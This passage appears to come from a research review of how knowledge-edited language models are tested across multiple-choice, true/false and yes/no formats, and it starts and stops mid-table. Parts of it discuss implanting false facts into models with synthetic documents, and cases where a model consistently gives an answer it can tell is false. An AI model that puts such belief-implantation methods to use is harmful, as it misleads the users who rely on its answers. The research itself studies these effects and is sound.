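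| Irrelevant | 17.6 | 69.4 | 21.9 | 20.0 |
| Supports a third answer | 31.5 | 53.6 | 36.6 | 30.1 |

When a passage supported the target answer, every model chose that answer in about nine out of ten cases. The models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit could therefore still match an answer to its letter, so their low scores without a passage probably come from preferring the wrong answer. Irrelevant passages, such as a text about a Scottish country house for a question about who discovered an asteroid, cut the unedited model's target choices by almost half. Because irrelevant text can shift the choices this much, they are weak evidence of what a model has stored.

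AlphaEdit's edits were also easier to override than its high selection score suggests. After a passage supporting the original answer, the edited model selected the target in 5.9 percent of cases, less often than the unedited model did. Gu and colleagues interpret this as oversensitivity to context. However, users often want an assistant to answer from a document they have just provided, and this test cannot distinguish that behaviour from a weak edit.

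Language models often favour particular letters regardless of the options' content. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, found this in 20 models and traced it mainly to a prior preference for certain letter tokens. In *SCOPE* (2025), LLaMA models chose the first option most often on questions with four or five options. The templates that Gu and colleagues print always list the original answer first, so a model that favours "A" would appear to have kept the original fact.

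They checked for this by reversing the options, which changed the unedited model's share of target choices by only 2.3 points, about as much as rewording the template did. But they report this check only for the unedited model, and a thousand edits could change a model's preference for a letter.

Similar averages can also hide many individual reversals. Suppose that each question falls into one of four groups: the model always picks the target, always picks the original answer, always says "A", or always says "B". The share of target choices is then

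target listed first: T + A = 40.7 percent
target listed second: T + B = 38.4 percent,

where T, A and B are the shares of questions on which the model always picks the target, the first option or the second. Subtracting gives A − B = 2.3 points, which is all that the averages reveal. The share of questions on which the answer depends on the order is A + B, and this could be as low as 2.3 percent or, if T is zero, as high as 79.1 percent.

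Park and Lee (2026) prove in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* that, when every option appears equally often in every position, the unevenness of a model's letter choices equals the share of questions whose answer changes with the order, multiplied by how strongly those changing answers lean towards particular letters. An even overall spread can therefore mean that few answers change, or that many change in directions that cancel out. Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, changes were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. An edit that strengthens the new answer without suppressing the old one could give the two answers similar probabilities. Asking every question in both orders and reporting how often the answer changes would distinguish these unstable choices from a firm preference for the original answer.

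Choosing the edited answer is not conclusive evidence of belief either. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a much larger model than those in most editing studies, and tested it with questions offering one true and one false answer. For comparison, they told an unedited model to pretend that the false fact was true. It did well on the two-option questions and on open ones, but poorly once they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. A model can therefore choose the edited answer consistently even if it can still tell that the answer is false. A choice between two letters is not enough to establish what Gu and colleagues call "belief", whichever letter the model picks.

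### Other multiple-choice tests of edited facts

Some results described as multiple choice involve no list of options. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) uses the term for the usual CounterFact comparison of two probabilities. Under this rule, MEMIT scored 86.6 percent in GPT-J, the highest of four editors, but it scored 46.2 percent and ranked third when the model had to generate the answer. The two scores differ because the scoring rules differ, and neither measures whether the model could choose the target from a list.

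In *Event-level Knowledge Editing*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024) did show the options, and they found the opposite pattern. They edited in events, such as a footballer's transfer, and asked about likely consequences, such as the trend in a club's ticket revenue. After fine-tuning, GPT-J chose the right one of three options for 41.3 percent of questions, but only 4.8 percent of its free-text answers earned full marks from GPT-4. Guessing would score about 33 percent with the options and close to zero in free text. The questions are also about the consequences of an edit, so a model could have learned about the transfer and still answer them wrongly.

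The most direct evidence apart from Gu and colleagues' comes from *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024). They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B) to give 16 or 64 athletes a new sport. Some versions of the training changed the whole network, others changed the components that most affected the output, and one changed only the "fact lookup" layers, the feed-forward modules where information about an athlete's sport first builds up. All versions did almost perfectly on the training prompt, "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of". Guo and colleagues then showed the models a few worked multiple-choice examples and asked them to choose from four sports. Only the fact-lookup edits carried over to this format to a meaningful degree, scoring more than 40 percentage points higher than the other versions.

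This advantage depended on the kind of edit. When Guo and colleagues moved every athlete in one sport to golf, most versions did about equally well on the multiple-choice questions. The models could then learn a general rule, such as replacing basketball with golf, instead of a separate change for each athlete. On CounterFact, the fact-lookup edits again did best. Guo and colleagues listed the true answer, the edit target and two other wrong answers in random order, which avoids the fixed arrangement that complicates Gu and colleagues' results.

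Guo and colleagues give exact figures for a related task, in which they trained the models to forget which athletes play basketball without teaching them replacement facts.

| Part of the network changed | Still completes with the true sport (%) | Still selects the true sport (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Components with most influence on the output (attribution patching) | 0.0 | 76.7 |
| All feed-forward modules | 0.0 | 27.9 |
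| Whole network | 0.0 | 19.6 |
| Fact-lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 |

All four versions look equally successful on the completion prompt, but in the first row the model could still pick the true sport for three quarters of the athletes. These percentages do not apply directly to edits, because removing a fact is a different task from replacing it.

Guo and colleagues identified layers 2 to 8 in Llama-3-8B for the sports facts, which overlap with layers 4 to 8, the ones AlphaEdit changed in Gu and colleagues' experiment. RLEdit and UltraEdit changed layers 11 to 15 and 18 to 24. The overlap suggests that edits to earlier layers carry over better to multiple choice, but the three editors also differ in how they calculate their changes, and nobody has yet tested one of them at both depths.

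## Judging the edited fact true or false

A true/false prompt already contains the edit target, and the correct reply is a different word. If an edited model has to judge the statement "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", replying "English", the word the edit made more probable, would be wrong. The model has to compare the language in the statement with the one it now associates with Darrieux, and reply "True" if they match. A multiple-choice question also calls for a word other than the target, but it shows the original answer too, so the model only has to prefer one to the other, while a true/false prompt requires it to decide whether to accept the claim.

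Liu and colleagues tested nine editing methods by asking edited models to judge the new facts true or false, and found that the models accept far fewer of these facts than they complete correctly. After editing with MEMIT, for example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct completed 98.2 percent of CounterFact edits correctly but scored 64.6 percent when judging the same facts.

### The fact-checking experiment

All nine editors were locate-then-edit methods: MEMIT, AlphaEdit, EMMET, PMET, PRUNE, RECT, AdaEdit, NAMET and MEMIT-LTI. Liu and colleagues used each of them to make 2,000 edits, in batches of 100, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They did this for each of four datasets: CounterFact, zsRE, WikiCounterfact and MQuAKE.

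The system message for the judgment contains the strict fact-checker instructions and tells the model to decide "based only on your knowledge" and to give no explanation. The user message contains only the statement, such as "Carl Sagan is employed by British Broadcasting Corporation", and the model's reply starts after the word "Answer:".

The table shows some of the results, including the most unusual one, in the last row.

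| Model | Editor | Dataset | Gives the target, exact match (%) | True/false accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | MEMIT | CounterFact | 98.2 | 64.6 |
| Llama | AlphaEdit | CounterFact | 95.6 | 76.5 |
| Llama | AlphaEdit | WikiCounterfact | 65.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama | MEMIT | MQuAKE | 96.7 | 32.8 |
| Qwen | MEMIT | CounterFact | 93.4 | 37.3 |
| Qwen | MEMIT | zsRE | 96.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen | AlphaEdit | MQuAKE | 14.2 | 16.8 |
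| Qwen | EMMET | MQuAKE | 38.2 | 74.1 |

Averaging over the nine editors gives a clearer view of the differences between models and datasets.

| Dataset | Llama, gives the target (%) | Llama, true/false (%) | Qwen, gives the target (%) | Qwen, true/false (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 97.5 | 63.2 | 86.7 | 31.8 |
| zsRE | 95.2 | 64.9 | 87.6 | 49.6 |
| WikiCounterfact | 73.2 | 60.6 | 44.4 | 15.0 |
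| MQuAKE | 92.4 | 29.5 | 58.5 | 21.7 |

True/false accuracy was lower than exact-match efficacy in 67 of the 72 combinations of model, editor and dataset. Most of the five exceptions are Qwen combinations in which edits rarely worked. If efficacy only requires the target to be more probable than the original answer, it exceeds true/false accuracy in all 72. For AlphaEdit on MQuAKE in Qwen, efficacy is 14.2 percent by exact match and 78.2 percent by probability, so whether true/false accuracy is lower depends on which measure is used.

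Failed edits are not a good explanation for the low accuracy in Llama. Liu and colleagues copied most of their settings from *AlphaEdit* (2024), which introduced the editor of that name. That paper and *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) both obtained an efficacy of 94.5 percent on zsRE in Llama 3, and Liu and colleagues obtained 94.2 percent. Their MEMIT edits had a probability-based efficacy of 99.6 percent on CounterFact, compared with 65.7 percent in *AlphaEdit*. This is probably because Liu and colleagues gave all the editors a technique from AlphaEdit that protects earlier edits from later batches.

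True/false accuracy depended more on the model than on the editor. On CounterFact, zsRE and WikiCounterfact, the worst editor in Llama had a higher true/false accuracy than the best one in Qwen. In Qwen, an editor's success on the edit prompt had little to do with its true/false accuracy. On WikiCounterfact, RECT gave the target for 61.6 percent of edits and EMMET for only 10.8 percent, but their true/false accuracies were 14.3 and 14.7 percent. If Qwen had used the edited facts in its judgments, RECT should have scored much higher than EMMET. Perhaps about 15 percent of Qwen's verdicts changed for reasons unrelated to the particular fact, such as a general disturbance from 2,000 edits.

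Llama's scores are lowest on MQuAKE. The dataset's creators kept only facts that unedited GPT-J could recall, so Llama could probably recall the original answers well too. That may have made it more likely to reject a statement that contradicted them, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

The researchers attribute the drop to a shortcut from the subject to the edit target, and point out that edited models also tend to output "English" after "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". Their argument assumes the two tasks are about equally difficult, so that only the way the model uses the edit could explain such a large gap. But the researchers also counted different facts for the two scores and prompted the model differently.

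### What the accuracy score counts

True/false accuracy here is not simply the share of new facts that the edited model accepts, because Liu and colleagues leave out statements that the model accepted both before and after editing, as well as those on which it gave no verdict beforehand. Written out, their score is

accuracy = statements accepted only after the edit ÷ (all statements with a verdict before the edit − statements accepted both times).

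An unedited model scores zero by this rule if it gives the same verdicts twice, because the rule excludes every statement the model accepts and leaves only the ones it rejects. The score does not measure how many of the new facts the model already accepted.

How far random verdicts fall below 50 percent depends on how many statements the unedited model accepted. Suppose the unedited model accepts 20 of 100 statements and rejects 80, and the edited model then answers true or false at random with equal probability.

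| Verdict before the edit | Verdict after the edit | Expected number | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | 40 | Success |
| False | False | 40 | Failure |
| True | True | 10 | Dropped |
| True | False | 10 | Failure |

The score is 40 out of 90, or about 44 percent. If the unedited model had accepted half of the statements, the same coin tosses would score 25 out of 75, or 33 percent. Qwen typically scores about 15 percent on WikiCounterfact and MQuAKE, well below what guessing would produce unless the unedited model had accepted most of the statements. Qwen was therefore probably rejecting most of the new facts on these datasets rather than guessing. Its scores on zsRE, from 45.6 to 55.4 percent, are close to those of a coin toss, although a model that accepted half of the facts for good reasons would score the same.

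If the edited model replies with something other than "True" or "False", the reply seems to count as a failure, because the rule removes such replies only when they come from the unedited model. An edited model that replied "English" to the Darrieux statement would therefore score the same as one that replied "False", even though the first would have a strong association between Darrieux and English that it couldn't use in this format, while the second would have rejected the new fact.

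One true statement that Liu and colleagues print is that the name of Kanye West's child is North West. If the model accepts this before and after editing, the statement does not count toward the score. If the model accepts it before editing but rejects it afterward, that counts as a failure. The model can therefore lose credit on true statements it accepted before editing, but cannot gain any.

Efficacy has no such exclusion, so the comparison is unfair to the true/false format, especially on zsRE, where the edit targets are true. According to *AlphaEdit*, unedited Llama 3 already had an efficacy of 37.0 percent on zsRE, compared with 7.9 percent on CounterFact. If it also accepted 37 percent of the zsRE statements before editing, and still accepted all of those afterwards, AlphaEdit's true/false accuracy of 70.9 percent would apply only to the other 63 percent, and the edited model would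 accept about 82 percent of all the statements. The gap to its efficacy of 94.2 percent would shrink from 23 points to about 12. The real adjustment could be larger, since language models often verify facts more reliably than they generate them, as Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) observe in *The Future of Facts*. On CounterFact, the same calculation raises AlphaEdit's 76.5 percent by only about 2 points, so the exclusion cannot explain much of the gap there.

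### Differences between the two prompts

Liu and colleagues define efficacy on the edit prompt alone and do not mention a chat template. The protocol they copied also seems to use the bare prompt, since *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* describes efficacy as a comparison of probabilities "on the editing prompt". But Liu and colleagues put the statement to be judged in a chat template below a system message, so the model faces an unfamiliar setting as well as a new task.

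The setting alone can lower scores. In one of Yang and colleagues' comparisons, adding a task instruction to the edit question lowered MEMIT's score by 14 points with the format unchanged, though the comparison used other facts and single edits. The average drop on CounterFact in Llama was 34 points. To separate the effect of the setting from that of the format, researchers could give the edited model the same system message but change the instruction to ask it to complete the sentence in one word. If the model still answered "English" to nearly every such prompt, the chat setting would not be the cause of the low true/false scores. Liu and colleagues do not report such a control.

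The instruction to be strict could make the model more likely to judge a statement false. Slocum and colleagues saw a similar effect with a much deeper kind of edit, for which they fine-tuned a model on 40,000 synthetic documents consistent with a false fact. One model, trained this way on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used that law to solve physics problems. But when they asked it to find what was false in a text that stated the law, it correctly picked out the law, drawing on knowledge it had not used to solve the problems. Gravity is an extreme case because so much else in a model's training contradicts the false law. Given the same request, the models did not identify most of the more plausible false facts as false.

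Damage to the model is another possible cause, since a model that can no longer judge statements will fail this test even if it has learned every edit. *AlphaEdit* tested edited Llama 3 models on six general language tasks, two of which resemble fact-checking because the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. After 2,000 edits with the older methods, scores on all six tasks were falling towards zero, while AlphaEdit kept them at the original level even after 3,000 edits. This is consistent with the true/false results on CounterFact in Llama, where AlphaEdit had the highest accuracy, 7 points above the next editor. Liu and colleagues' improved versions of the older methods probably did less damage than the originals. Even so, a set of true and false statements about unedited subjects would have shown whether the models could still do the task.

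### Adding the original answer

A fuller test also checks whether the edited model rejects the original fact, here that Darrieux's mother tongue is French. The average of the two success rates is the balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of new facts accepted + share of original facts rejected).

A model that answers "True" to everything scores 100 percent under Liu and colleagues' rule, but 50 percent on balanced accuracy. They do exclude statements that the unedited model already accepted, which guards against a bias towards "True" that existed before the edit but not against one that the edit created.

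Balanced accuracy can also hide important differences, so the table compares it with a stricter score that counts an edit only if the model judges both statements correctly.

| Behaviour of the model | New fact accepted (%) | Original fact rejected (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | Both right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still holds every original fact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always answers "True" | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
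| Always answers "False" | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Half of the edits work fully, half do nothing | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Every edit works | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Four very different models have a balanced accuracy of 50 percent. The two separate rates show which models always give the same answer, but only the last column distinguishes random guessing from edits that work half of the time. A model unaffected by the edits would score zero, not 50, because the edits reverse which answer counts as correct.

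Davidson and colleagues define a more general score for facts in a model's training data. Let α be the share of false statements in the test. The score is then

If a fraction α of the test statements are false, a model's accuracy at judging them is (1 − α) × the share of true statements it accepts + α × the share of false statements it rejects. Subtracting the larger of α and 1 − α shows how much more accurate the model is than a baseline that always gives the more common correct answer.

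The last term is the accuracy a model would get by always giving the more common answer. If half of the statements are false, the score is balanced accuracy minus 50 percent. If a tenth are false, the model needs a weighted accuracy above 90 percent to score above zero. In Liu and colleagues' test, every statement gives the new fact, so α is zero and the last term is 100 percent. Even a perfect edit could not score above zero, because always answering "True" would do equally well.

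Davidson and colleagues also found that the tendency to say yes varies between models and settings. They asked commercial models to check facts such as the scores of basketball games. On games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 accepted 80 percent of correct scores and rejected 88 percent of altered ones, for a balanced accuracy of 84 percent. With more reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 models became less biased towards acceptance, while OpenAI's models became more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements, which shows that acceptance rates can rise without a gain in knowledge.

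This could explain the unusual EMMET result in Qwen. EMMET's true/false accuracy on MQuAKE was 74.1 percent, while the other eight editors scored between 11.9 and 16.8. Yet Qwen gave the target for only 38.2 percent of these edits after editing with EMMET, and in Llama, EMMET had the lowest true/false accuracy of all nine editors on MQuAKE. Its 2,000 edits may have made Qwen answer "True" to almost anything, or may have taught it to recognise facts it could not yet produce. If Qwen had a general bias towards "True", it would also judge most of the original facts true.

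For most of the other results, leaving out the original facts does not weaken the finding that models accept fewer facts than they can complete. A bias towards "True" would raise the scores, so it cannot explain why they are low. A bias towards "False", from the strict instruction or from the edits, would lower them and could account for part of the gap. Including the original facts would not show whether a model has this bias, since a model that always answers "False" would correctly reject them all. Researchers would also need statements about unedited subjects that the model ought to accept.

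Rejecting the original fact is correct only if the relation allows a single answer. Kanye West has several children, and a city can have several twin cities, so a model may consistently accept both the old and the new statement. For facts with one answer, accepting both is an error, which Davidson and colleagues saw in models they had fine-tuned on updated facts. The choice of false statement also affects how hard the test is. Davidson and colleagues point out that a model can reject "banana" as the capital of France far more easily than "London". For an edited fact, the original answer is probably the hardest one to reject. A statement with a third language, such as Spanish, would show whether the edited model accepts any language for Darrieux.

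Slocum and colleagues applied the stricter rule, which requires both statements to be judged correctly, to a model's internal states instead of its replies. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements about general knowledge, using activations from layer 35 of an edited Llama 3.3 70B. An edit counted as a success only if the probe classified a statement of the implanted fact as true and a paired statement of the original fact as false. Fine-tuning on synthetic documents achieved a high success rate for all but the most implausible facts, but so did stating the false fact persuasively in the prompt. The prompted models gave up the false facts when challenged, so passing this test does not prove that a model has firmly adopted a fact. Slocum and colleagues also tested AlphaEdit and say this kind of editing performed poorly in all their evaluations.

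### Yes/no questions with a reasoning step

Another set of yes/no questions comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues, who built the DocTER benchmark from CounterFact edits. One edit makes Manila the twin city of Lyon. To test this indirectly, they had ChatGPT replace "Manila" with a description, which gave the question "Is the twin city of Lyon the capital city of the Philippines?" They reviewed the questions by hand and ended up with 583.

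These questions do not mention the edit target, Manila. The model has to recall that Manila is Lyon's twin city, connect it with the Philippines and answer "Yes". A wrong answer could come from any of these steps, so a low score does not show that the model would reject the statement "Lyon's twin city is Manila".

Wu, Wang and colleagues mainly studied editing from documents. They wrote a news article about each fact, again with ChatGPT, extracted fact triples from it and passed these to editing methods such as MEMIT. The extraction often went wrong, and most of the resulting edits failed in the two Llama models. These edits provide a useful comparison with edits made from the correct triples. Efficacy in the table is the share of edits for which the target is more probable than the original answer.

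| Source of the triples for MEMIT | LLaMA2-7B, efficacy (%) | LLaMA2-7B, yes/no (%) | LLaMA3.1-8B, efficacy (%) | LLaMA3.1-8B, yes/no (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted with language-processing tools | 19.5 | 55.7 | 19.8 | 43.6 |
| Extracted by ChatGPT | 22.7 | 48.1 | 23.6 | 37.0 |
| Correct triples from CounterFact | 91.7 | 56.1 | 96.3 | 46.5 |

Using correct triples instead of those from the language-processing tools raised efficacy by more than 70 points in both models, but raised yes/no accuracy by less than 1 point in LLaMA2-7B and about 3 points in LLaMA3.1-8B. MEMIT's edits therefore contributed almost nothing to the yes/no answers. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen, where success on the edit prompt also had little effect on the true-or-false judgments.

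Some of the models may have given the same answer to nearly every question. Several methods in LLaMA2-7B scored within a few hundredths of a point of 56.1 percent, and three methods in ChatGPT scored exactly 43.9 percent. The two figures add up to 100, as the scores for always answering "Yes" and always answering "No" would. Wu, Wang and colleagues do not report how many questions have "Yes" as the right answer, so this is only a guess. If it is right, MEMIT's 56.1 percent in LLaMA2-7B is what a model would score by giving the more common right answer every time. Balanced accuracy would have revealed this, because a constant answer always scores 50 percent on that measure.

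In-context editing did better. With the correct fact in the prompt, LLaMA3.1-8B answered 70.0 percent of the questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 89.0 percent when the worked examples in the prompt also spelled out the reasoning, such as a person's new nationality followed by the capital of that country. The edited fact was available in both cases, so many of the original errors must have come from the model failing to combine it with what it already knew. The gain was larger in ChatGPT, from 44.3 to 78.8 percent. Wu, Wang and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's safety training had made it less likely to reason directly from false facts. They did not try written-out reasoning with MEMIT's edits, so it is unclear whether those facts were missing or the model failed to use them.

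## How much of the difference comes from the format itself

Unedited models also get a fact right in one format and wrong in another. Suppose a model chooses the correct multiple-choice answer for only 80 percent of the facts it can state. If it can state an edited fact but doesn't choose it in multiple choice, the edited fact may be no different from any other. A gap between formats is evidence against an edit only if it is larger than the gap for facts the model learned in ordinary training.

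### The generation-verification gap in unedited models

Researchers call the difference between producing an answer and judging one the generation-verification gap. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) starts with the simplest test, asking a model a question and then asking it whether its own answer is correct. *RankAlign* (2025) checks whether, across a whole set of candidate answers, the ones a model is more likely to give are also the ones it is more likely to accept.

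*Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, by Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), has the most useful measurements for the formats compared here. The team rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice exam questions as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three wordings of each, and kept 2,366 of the questions for testing. A model counts as solving a question in a given format if it gets at least two of the three wordings right. GLM4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, solved 62.6 percent as true/false, 47.7 percent as multiple choice, 26.6 percent as open questions and 24.8 percent as fill-in-the-blank.

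Guessing could fully explain why the model scores higher on true/false questions than on open ones. A model that can answer a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest would get k + (1 − k)/2 of the true/false questions right on average. A true/false score of 62.6 percent would then mean that k is about 25 percent, which is close to the model's score on open questions.

The same calculation fits the large commercial models that Davidson and colleagues tested on stock-market closing values, basketball scores and lottery numbers. Averaged over the three, GPT 5.4 produced 45 percent of the answers and judged 73 percent of statements correctly. Getting those 45 percent right and half of the rest by chance would give 72.5 percent. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures are 65 and 83 percent, against a prediction of 82.5. The gap is larger for some individual sets of questions. On basketball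 games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced half of the scores, which predicts a balanced accuracy of 75 percent, but it reached 84.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) reports larger differences in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can supply it after reading the passage before it in the original article, and as known only if the model also answers four separate questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 percent without a reasoning step. Part of this difference comes from the definitions, because encoding requires passing only one of two tests, while knowing requires answering all four questions. A model that answered each question correctly 92 percent of the time, independently, would answer all four correctly only 72 percent of the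 time.

Their result on reversed questions is harder to attribute to definitions. A model may answer correctly when asked where Oasis played their first gig, but not when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Models did worse on reversed questions when they had to write the answer, but no worse when they could choose it from a list.

A gap can also be legitimate. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" both name a sudden blockage of blood to the heart, so a good model should accept both, though it will seldom write the second. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, correct for this by asking for wrong answers as well as right ones:

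corrected score = log P(answer | request for a correct answer) − log P(answer | request for an incorrect answer).

The derivation of the score assumes an idealised speaker who never gives a reply it believes is wrong when asked for a right one, or a reply it believes is right when asked for a wrong one. For such a speaker, the odds of accepting an answer equal the ratio of the two probabilities, multiplied by a factor that compares how readily it uses the phrase in each case. If it uses the phrase equally readily in both cases, the factor is 1 and the corrected score equals the log-odds of acceptance.

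The correction by Rodriguez and colleagues suggests a useful test for edited facts, which they did not study. If the Darrieux edit also makes the model say "English" when asked for a language that is *not* her mother tongue, the subtraction would cancel much of the edit's apparent success. A low acceptance rate would be consistent with the corrected score.

### Facts learned from varied text

To see how the gap arises, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts that models could not have seen before, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact and fine-tuned all the weights of eight open models on them. The models were a smaller version (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger version (11 to 14 billion) of each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2. The training included no questions and no true/false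 judgments. After every pass through the data, they asked the models to name the cure and to judge proposed cures.

In every model, verification improved before generation. At one stage the models judged statements well above chance but could produce almost none of the answers, so guessing does not explain the gap. The gap closed with more training, and sooner in the larger models, but part of it remained in Phi-4 Mini (3.8 billion parameters) at the end of training. The training loss, which measures how well a model predicts the training sentences, fell steadily and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

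The false statements in the test may have made verification too easy. They paired an invented answer with a real question, such as Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria. Davidson and colleagues avoided pairing an invented disease with the wrong invented drug because they judged that such a question has no clear answer. But a model that had learned only that strange drug names go with strange disease names could accept the true statements and reject the false ones without knowing which drug cures which disease.

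Verification also lasted longer. During further training on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences, the models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined slowly and levelled off, at a higher level in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the facts.

### Old and new answers accepted together

In a third phase, Davidson and colleagues changed the facts by replacing the original answer with a new one in all ten sentences, then trained the models on the new versions. The models soon gave the new answer to direct questions and almost stopped giving the old one, but when asked to judge the two, they accepted both. The researchers call this a *multi-verse* state and attribute it to the training data, in which no sentence said that the old answer was now wrong.

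A true/false test reveals this state only if it includes the original facts. If a multiple-choice question lists both answers, the model could choose either. The evidence for this state has the same weakness as the earlier test. Nobody asked the models about a third invented drug, so they may have remembered the old answer, or they may have been willing to accept any invented drug for that disease.

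Davidson and colleagues looked for a similar effect in commercial models, using the weekly Billboard song chart. They asked the models whether a given song held a given rank in a given week. Some false statements named a random song from the top ten, and others named the song that held that rank a few weeks earlier or later. In a regression, using a song from a nearby week cut the odds of a correct rejection by roughly 40 percent in both GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The effect was strongest for adjacent weeks. Gemini was about as easily misled by songs from later weeks as by songs from earlier ones. A song that reached the rank later cannot be an outdated answer, so at least some of these errors probably come from confusing neighbouring dates.

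### Why edited facts show the opposite pattern

In these experiments, models recognised facts before they could produce them. Locate-then-edit methods often produce the reverse. The models that Liu and colleagues edited could complete many facts that they did not identify as true. One possible explanation is that text in varied wordings builds knowledge that a model can use in several ways, while an edit computed from one prompt mostly affects that prompt. But the two studies differ in almost every other respect.

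| | Davidson and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Invented, and later changed | About real subjects, often replacing an answer from pretraining |
| Method | Fine-tuning on ten sentences per fact | Weight change computed from one prompt per fact |
| Models | Eight, with 3 to 14 billion parameters | Two, with 7 and 8 billion |
| Test of production | A question absent from training | The edit prompt itself |
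| Judgment prompt | Reasoning first, then "True" or "False" | One word, no explanation, strict fact-checker |
| Judgment score | Balanced accuracy | New facts only, leaving out those accepted both before and after |

The results of the production tests are the hardest to reconcile. Liu and colleagues prompted the model with the same words they used to make the edit. The equivalent test for the invented facts would be to have the models finish one of the ten training sentences, but Davidson and colleagues do not report how well the models did that. The training loss was already falling while the models still failed the questions, so the models may have learned to finish the sentences first, then to judge statements, and finally to answer questions. The same order could hold for edited facts. Few studies have used direct questions to test edits made with statements, so the existing results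 do not rule this out.

Competition from the original answer may also explain the difference. A model starts with no answer about an invented drug, whereas "English" has to displace "French". The update phase is the fairer comparison because the models had already learned an answer by then, and they did accept the new ones. An existing answer therefore does not always block acceptance, though one learned from ten recent sentences is probably weaker than one learned throughout pretraining.

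Reasoning could matter as well. Calderon and colleagues found that it recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly. Davidson and colleagues found that raising the reasoning effort from low to medium left generation almost unchanged in the commercial models they tested. These results are compatible, because the first compares reasoning with none and the second compares two amounts of it, and more reasoning is unlikely to help a model recall an arbitrary fact such as a lottery number. Liu and colleagues allowed no reasoning. If they had, the edited models might have recalled either the new fact or the original one before giving a verdict.

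A direct comparison would teach the same model the same facts by both methods, then test each version with both judgment prompts. If the edits still lagged on judgment when the model could reason first, the learning method would be the more likely cause.

### Training ordinary models on several formats

Liu, Zheng and colleagues also tested whether training can make a model less dependent on format. They fine-tuned GLM4-9B on their exam questions under several conditions. In one, every training question appeared in all four formats. In another, a random 30 percent of the questions did, and the rest remained multiple choice. A control condition had the same number of training examples as the 30 percent version, all multiple choice.

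| Questions solved by GLM4-9B (%) | Multiple choice | True/false | Fill in the blank | Open question | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.7 | 62.6 | 24.8 | 26.6 | 12.1 |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2 | 63.5 | 22.6 | 26.6 | 12.1 |
| 30% in four formats | 51.6 | 73.9 | 28.0 | 30.7 | 17.0 |
| All in four formats | 52.7 | 77.5 | 32.5 | 34.2 | 19.6 |

Extra multiple-choice training improved scores only on multiple choice, apart from a one-point gain on true/false. Training on mixed formats improved scores in every format. The test questions did not appear in the training data in any format, so the model was not simply memorising their answers. Choosing the 30 percent from questions on which the model was most inconsistent before training raised the last column slightly further, to 17.8 percent. In Llama-3.1-8B, full four-format training doubled the share solved in all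 formats, from 6.7 to 13.4 percent, while multiple-choice training again made almost no difference. Model size had a larger effect. The 32-billion-parameter GLM4 solved 26.0 percent in all four formats before this training and 31.1 percent after it.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues measure consistency by dividing the share of questions a model solves in all four formats by the share it solves in at least one. The untrained 9-billion-parameter model scores 15.8 percent, but lucky guesses inflate the divisor, since random guessing would solve half of the true/false questions. Blanks are much harder to fill by luck. Of the questions that the model solved as blanks, it solved 49 percent in all four formats before training, 53 percent after multiple-choice training and about 60 percent after either version of mixed training. On this measure, training still improves consistency, and the inconsistency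 looks less severe.

Some of the true/false gain may be specific to the dataset. True/false scores rose by 15 points on the researchers' own questions but by only 0.1 points on BIG-Bench Hard, an outside collection of difficult tasks, where open answers improved by 1.2 points. The same language models wrote the training and test statements, so GLM4 may have learned how those models tend to phrase false statements.

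Other researchers train a model's generation and judgment to agree. *RankAlign* adjusts the model's judgments to match the ranking implied by its generation, and reduces the gap between them by 31.8 percent on average. Rodriguez and colleagues mostly train generation to follow judgment, and raise the correlation between the two by up to 27 points over the best earlier method. Neither study included edited facts, where the direction of training would matter a great deal. If a model writes "English" but judges the statement false, training its judgments to match its writing would spread the edit, while the reverse would tend to undo it.

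### Correcting a format gap: a worked example

Suppose a researcher edits 1,000 facts and tests each as a completion and as a choice between the edit target and the original answer. For comparison, the researcher runs both tests on 1,000 unedited facts of the same kinds, chosen so that the model completes them correctly as often as it completes the edited facts with the edit target. In the choice test, the unedited facts have a plausible wrong answer as the second option. All the numbers in this example are invented.

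| Facts and model | Writes the right answer (%) | Selects it (%) |
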